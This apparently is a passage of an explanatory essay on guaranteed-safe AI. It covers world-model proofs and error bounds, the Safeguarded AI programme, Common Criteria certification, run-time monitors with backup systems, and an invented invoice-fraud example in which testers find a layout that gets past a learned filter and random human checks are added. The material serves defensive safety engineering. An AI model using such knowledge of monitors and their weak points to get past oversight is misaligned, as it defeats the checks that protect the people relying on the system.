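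The proof holds relative to the world model, and deployment replaces that model with the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues include an error term for this substitution. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model should meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound is slightly sharper than the qε bound, but it still requires evidence that the model's error probability is at most ε per step.

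In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects that the proposal still requires developers to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer them to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. He also considers the weights of even small language models far too large for verification tools.

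*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the original paper's co-authors, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. In the robot example, engineers could assume that the brakes slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second every second. The monitor would then allow 8 metres for stopping from 4 metres per second, which would be safe on the wet floor too. The robot would be slower, but the engineers wouldn't need to know exactly how wet the floor was.

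This is a good answer when people can name a limit that reality won't exceed. The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless to humans is far beyond current biology, partly because scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that one could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a whole body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is sound only if scientists have identified every way into a cell, and it doesn't cover harm by other routes. A cautious model can allow for unknown quantities, but not for a mechanism its designers never thought of.

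Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions along only one path, while a guarantee has to cover every path. Their point that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world is stronger. A world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

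They also want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system if the two disagree. The monitor can't always turn the system off, because a moving car still has to be controlled.

Both sides accept limits on where the approach will work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

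Safeguarded AI, a large public research programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), pursues this approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why it had dropped plans to fund specialised AI systems for this work. General models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026, timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verified safeguards had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where the gap between model and world is often smaller because much of what matters is software. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

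### Certifying a component that nobody can specify

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Patel (2026), who has worked in an evaluation laboratory, explains in *SoK* that the vendor lists its claims about the product in a document called the Security Target. The laboratory tests the product only against that document. A certificate covers one version in one configuration, and doesn't mean that the product has no vulnerabilities.

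A laboratory has little to test if the vendor can't say what a network should do. The vendor could then exclude the network from the evaluation or list its correct behaviour as an assumption. Patel describes vendors doing this with ordinary functions, such as relying on a customer's own directory to check who is logging in. Each exclusion or assumption may be reasonable, but with enough of them the certificate covers almost nothing. A certificate that assumed a network's correct behaviour would resemble a random-oracle proof, because both leave out the hardest part of the argument.

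Retraining makes this harder because each new set of weights is a new version. Patel lists AI components among the open problems for a system that evaluates fixed products at one moment.

The rules are stricter for one familiar ideal object, the source of perfectly random bits. Under the US scheme, vendors must explain where a device's randomness physically comes from, test the source, and estimate from its raw output how unpredictable it is. This evidence can be hard to get, because the source may sit inside another company's chip, whose maker won't document it, and some devices have no way to show the raw output. Certification also misses some serious flaws. Patel mentions a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and connecting a paperclip to an internal line.

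Safety engineers can sometimes specify the whole system rather than the network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can define safe behaviour for a self-driving car even though nobody can define correct object recognition. In aviation, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a way to certify advanced controllers that engineers can't verify to current standards, by verifying the monitor, the switching logic and the backup instead. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

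This works only if the monitor has reliable information. If it uses the same learned vision system as the controller, both may miss the same obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that duplicating a learned component offers little protection against such shared faults and that different algorithms or sensors are a better choice.

### An invented example: a filter for invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices from its registered suppliers. Up to 10,000 invoices arrive each month, none for more than £1,000, and a learned filter is supposed to hold back the fraudulent ones. The company wants the chance of losing more than £50,000 to fraud in a month to be at most 0.001. It has a proof that, with a perfect filter, the chance is at most 0.0001. This bound allows for the possibility that someone breaks into the payment software.

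The proof uses one property of the filter, that it never passes a fraudulent invoice. (Holding back a genuine invoice delays a payment but doesn't lose money to fraud.)

The simplest way to allow for errors is to assume that each fraudulent invoice passes with probability at most ε, whatever came before. The qε term then has to stay below 0.0009, so ε must be below 9 × 10^-8. But the company loses more than £50,000 only if at least 51 fraudulent invoices pass. With ε = 0.003, at most 30 would pass on average even if all 10,000 were fraudulent, and the chance of 51 or more is about 0.0003. A theorem that counts the errors can therefore tolerate an error rate more than 30,000 times higher.

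The filter catches all of 1,000 fraudulent invoices from earlier years, which supports an error rate below 0.003 with 95% confidence. The company then hires testers to attack the filter, and after 400 attempts they find a layout that passes every time. An attacker who discovers this layout needs 51 more invoices to exceed the loss limit, and further tests on old invoices wouldn't change that.

So the company adds a random check. For each invoice that the filter passes, a computer decides at random, with probability 20%, whether an employee must phone the supplier before payment. The employee uses the number in the company's own records. If the supplier didn't send the invoice, all automatic payments stop for the rest of the month and staff take over.

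If employees carry out each of these checks properly with probability at least 0.8, whatever happened before, then each fraudulent invoice that passes the filter stops the system with probability at least 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The chance that 51 pass without stopping it is at most 0.84^51, or about 0.00014.

| Part | What has to be true | Evidence | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment software | The proof's other assumptions hold | The original proof and a review of the code | 0.0001 |
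| Filter | Nothing | None needed | 0 |
| Phone checks | Employees do at least 80% properly | They caught 170 of 200 planted invoices | 0.00014 |
| Random selection | Nobody can predict it | A cryptographic generator with a secret seed | Negligible |
| Total | | | 0.00024 |

The test of the phone checks supports the 80% figure with 95% confidence. Such a test can give too high a figure up to 5% of the time, which is far more than the whole budget, so the total of 0.00024 holds only if the 80% figure is right. The company has some margin, because the total stays below 0.001 if employees do at least 65% of the checks properly. An attacker can't lower that share by changing an invoice's layout, because the check doesn't depend on it. Careless employees could lower it, so the company should keep planting invoices and compare results between employees.

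The new design requires up to about 2,000 phone calls a month. The filter is still useful because it stops most fraud early and makes shutdowns rare, and the company can retrain it without repeating the safety argument. If the company had an AI agent handle the calls, it would need new evidence for the 80% figure.
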